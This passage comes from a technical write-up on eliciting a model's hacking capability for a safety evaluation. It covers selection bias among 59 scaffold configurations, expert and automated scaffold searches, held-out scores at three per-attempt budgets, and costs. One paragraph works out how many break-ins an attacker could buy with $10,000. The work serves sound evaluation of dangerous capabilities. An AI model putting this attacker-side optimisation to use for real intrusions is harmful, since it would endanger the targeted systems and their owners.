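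The top 5% may contain a configuration far better than the best of 59 draws, depending on the space. Oh and colleagues plotted a version of the compiler LLVM that also had 1,024 configurations, and its performance changed at an almost constant rate from the best configuration to the worst. In a space like that, the best of 59 draws is close to the maximum. But 59 draws would probably miss the few outstanding configurations in a space like axTLS or ToyBox.

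### How much of the best score is luck

The configuration that scored 43% probably had some luck. To see how large this selection optimism can be, imagine that all 59 configurations have a true success rate of 30%. The standard error of each score on 200 tasks is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or 3.2 points. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the largest of n draws from a bell curve. On average it lies

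(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.31 for n = 59. If the errors were independent, the best of the 59 would therefore appear 2.31 × 3.2, or about 7.5 points, better than it is. A companion formula puts the standard deviation of that excess at about 1.5 points, so an excess of 6 to 9 points would be typical.

The errors aren't independent, because every configuration is tested on the same 200 tasks. If those tasks are easy, all the scores rise together and no configuration gains a lead. Given the rerun noise measured above, differences in task difficulty contribute 2.5 points to the 3.2-point error and reruns contribute 2.0 (their squares add). If all configurations have the same chance of success on any given task, only rerun noise can separate them, and the winner's expected lead over the true average falls to 4.6 points. If configurations suit different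 tasks, one can also win because the set contains many tasks that suit it, and the expected lead is between 4.6 and 7.5 points.

Selection optimism is smaller when some configurations really are better than others. It is roughly the winner's lead over the average, multiplied by the share of score variance that comes from noise. Here the winner leads by 17 points, and the noise share is 2.0² / 7.4², or about 7%.

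| Case | Noise in each score | Expected luck in the best of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good configurations, independent errors | 3.2 points | 7.5 points |
| Equally good configurations, same tasks | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Configurations that differ as in the example, same tasks | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Rerunning the winner on the same tasks would remove any advantage from random variation between runs, but not any advantage from tasks that happened to suit it. Testing it on fresh tasks removes both, because those tasks were not used to choose it.

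Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect with eleven openly available models on mathematics and law questions. They compared the winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it with a reference score. The winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points higher on average, depending on the subject and the search method. Some of that gap is not luck, because the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts.

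### Searching from the best configuration

Experts now spend 2,400 attempts on the search tasks, starting from the best random draws and the formula's highest predictions. They may rewrite prompts and add tools, so they aren't limited to the original 1,024 configurations. An automated optimiser begins with the same draws and predictions and gets another 2,400 attempts, enough for 60 tests of 40 tasks each.

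The $10 limit has to cover everything a configuration does. In one search shown by Ursekar and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 tried scaffolds that made three to six parallel attempts at each question. Without a limit, a scaffold like that could score higher just by spending more.

The optimiser also has to divide its tests between trying new scaffolds and re-testing promising old ones. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) studied the same choice in a simulated laboratory, where five language models had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. In the main experiment, three models used 75% to 94% of their measurements to re-test candidates. A fourth used only 14% for re-tests and often relied on a single reading. All five ended with worse candidates than a simple fixed rule that used about 24% of its measurements for re-tests.

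When Karim and Keon replayed the fourth model's searches with a final round of re-tests, the re-tests recovered only about a quarter of what the model had lost by picking the wrong candidate. The evaluators therefore make the optimiser re-test its leading scaffold throughout the search, using a quarter of its tests. The best share for scaffolds could be quite different, since the best fixed rules on data from two real proteins re-tested almost nothing.

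On the search tasks, the experts reach 56% and the optimiser 53%.

### Held-out tasks and several budgets

The evaluators run three finalists on the 200 held-out tasks. They include the best random draw to see how much the later searches added. They also repeat the test at a quarter of the budget and at four times the budget.

| Finalist | $2.50 an attempt | $10 an attempt | $40 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
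| Best random draw | 29% | 40% | 46% |
| Optimiser's scaffold | 24% | 46% | 60% |
| Experts' scaffold | 35% | 49% | 57% |

At $10, the experts' scaffold drops from 56% on the search tasks to 49%. Most of Ursekar and colleagues' finalists dropped in much the same way. The 95% interval is 41% to 57%, widened because 49% is the best of three. A second run on the same tasks would narrow it by less than a point on either side. Adding tasks would narrow it more, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set.

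The measured curve takes the highest score in each column, which gives 35%, 49% and 60%. The intervals for the top two scaffolds overlap heavily at $40, so the evaluators can't tell which is better there. They also searched only at $10, and a search at $40 might find a stronger scaffold.

The most important column depends on the attacker's goal. If attempts succeed as often as in the test and there are enough targets, $10,000 buys about 1,400 break-ins at $2.50 per attempt, 490 at $10 and 150 at $40. Spending little on each target therefore produces the most victims, while spending more gives a better chance of breaking into a particular one.

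### What the evaluators can report

The best random draw scored 43% on the search tasks, but another of the 59 may be better and have been unlucky. Adding 6.3 points (3.14 standard deviations of rerun noise) covers all 59 at once with 95% confidence. That gives 49.3%, which the evaluators round up to 50%. The sample may also have missed the top 5% entirely, so the confidence in the combined statement is 90%. The evaluators could then defend this report:

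> At $10 an attempt, our best configuration solved 49% of 200 held-out tasks (95% interval 41% to 57%), compared with 17% for the baseline. The 49% is a lower bound on what an attacker with this budget could achieve. With 90% confidence, at most 5% of the 1,024 configurations on our published list have a true success rate above 50% on our 200 search tasks. We add 10 percentage points to the 49% to allow for prompts, tools and scaffolds outside that list, which gives a planning figure of 59%. This allowance is a judgement, and the true figure could be higher.

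The evaluators have to justify the 10-point allowance separately. It is supported by AISI's two weeks of work on an already improved hacking scaffold, which added nearly 10 points. It is also supported by Ursekar and colleagues' command-line tasks, where searches that started from the strongest scaffold closed only 2% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. But Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when Claude Code replaced an older scaffold. The allowance is therefore reasonable if the evaluators' scaffold is already good, but much too small if it lacks something basic.

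They should also decide in advance where to add the allowance. Adding it to the top of the interval would give 67%. If a developer treats 65% as dangerous, the model crosses that threshold only on this calculation.

### One omitted tool

Suppose the evaluators hadn't thought of the document collection. Their list would have nine options, giving 512 configurations. Going by the effects they measured, the best of 59 random draws would score about 32% instead of 43%. The percentile guarantee would still be correct for the shorter list, and the evaluators couldn't tell from the sample that an option was missing.

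*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) provides a real example, with F1 scores for every on/off combination of five scaffold components, tested with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 100 HotpotQA questions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The best configuration with a component labelled T scored 0.284, while the best without it scored 0.099. Someone who left out T could have tested all 16 remaining combinations, found the best one, and still reported only about a third of the score the model reached with T.

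The experts and the optimiser give some protection because they can add options that aren't on the list. Having an outside specialist review the list before testing may be cheaper. The list will still omit any option that nobody thinks of, so the percentile guarantee can't replace the separate allowance.

### When to estimate again

Some later observations should make the evaluators repeat the work:

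- Someone else's scaffold scores above 57% on the held-out tasks at $10 an attempt.
- A new kind of tool adds more than 10 points to the best configuration.
- The price of running the model falls to a quarter. The attacker could then buy a $40 attempt for $10, and the 60% already measured at $40 exceeds the planning figure.
- A much better model for writing scaffolds appears.
- Held-out tasks leak, or the records show that the agent had access the evaluators didn't intend.
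- The developer changes the weights or releases a new model.

The last case needs new measurements even if the models are similar. When Ursekar and colleagues moved finished scaffolds to models that the search hadn't used, the scaffolds kept only part of their gain on three of the four benchmarks.

The evaluators can check the first two cases cheaply, since one run on 200 tasks costs $2,000. Rerun noise gives the measured difference between two scaffolds on the same tasks a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point gain. But if the evaluators use the held-out tasks for many checks and keep the winners, selection optimism will inflate the results again and they will need new tasks.

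### What it costs, and what experts alone would find

| Step | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs and repairs | 100 | $1,000 |
| Rerun noise | 1,200 | $12,000 |
| Screening 32 configurations | 1,280 | $12,800 |
| 59 random configurations | 11,800 | $118,000 |
| Expert search | 2,400 | $24,000 |
| Automated search | 2,400 | $24,000 |
| Held-out tests, including the baseline | 2,000 | $33,500 |
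| Total | 21,180 | $225,300 |

These figures leave out salaries and the optimiser's own computing. The random draws account for more than half of the total. The evaluators could first run all 59 configurations on 50 tasks, then only the best 15 on the other 150. That would cut the random draws to 5,200 attempts and $52,000, with a small risk of dropping the best configuration early.

The evaluators' choice of method depends on the price of an attempt. Liu and Han paid $0.39 to $0.42 for each attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 at a hard coding task. At $0.40 an attempt, running the 59 draws on 200 tasks each would cost about $4,700, and running all 1,024 configurations would cost about $82,000. With the full run, the evaluators would measure the whole declared space and need no percentile guarantee. They would still have to retest the top-scoring configuration on fresh tasks, since the best scorer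 among 1,024 equally good configurations would look up to 10.5 points better than it is.

Expert elicitation alone would need only the pilot runs, the expert search, and a held-out test of one configuration and the baseline. These total 2,900 attempts and cost $29,000, about an eighth of the full cost. The lower bound might well be similar, since the experts found the best scaffold at $10 in this example, but they might have done worse without the screening results and the good starting points.

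The other $196,300 pays for the percentile guarantee, estimates of which options matter, an independent search and scores at two more budgets. Whether these are worth buying depends on the experts' result. If their score exceeds the danger threshold, the evaluators can stop, because a higher score wouldn't change the decision. If it is below the threshold, the extra steps can show whether the experts missed something on the declared list. Another option is a second expert team, whose search would cost about $24,000. Its search wouldn't estimate the share of better configurations, but it could find a tool missing from the list, which random draws from that list cannot do.
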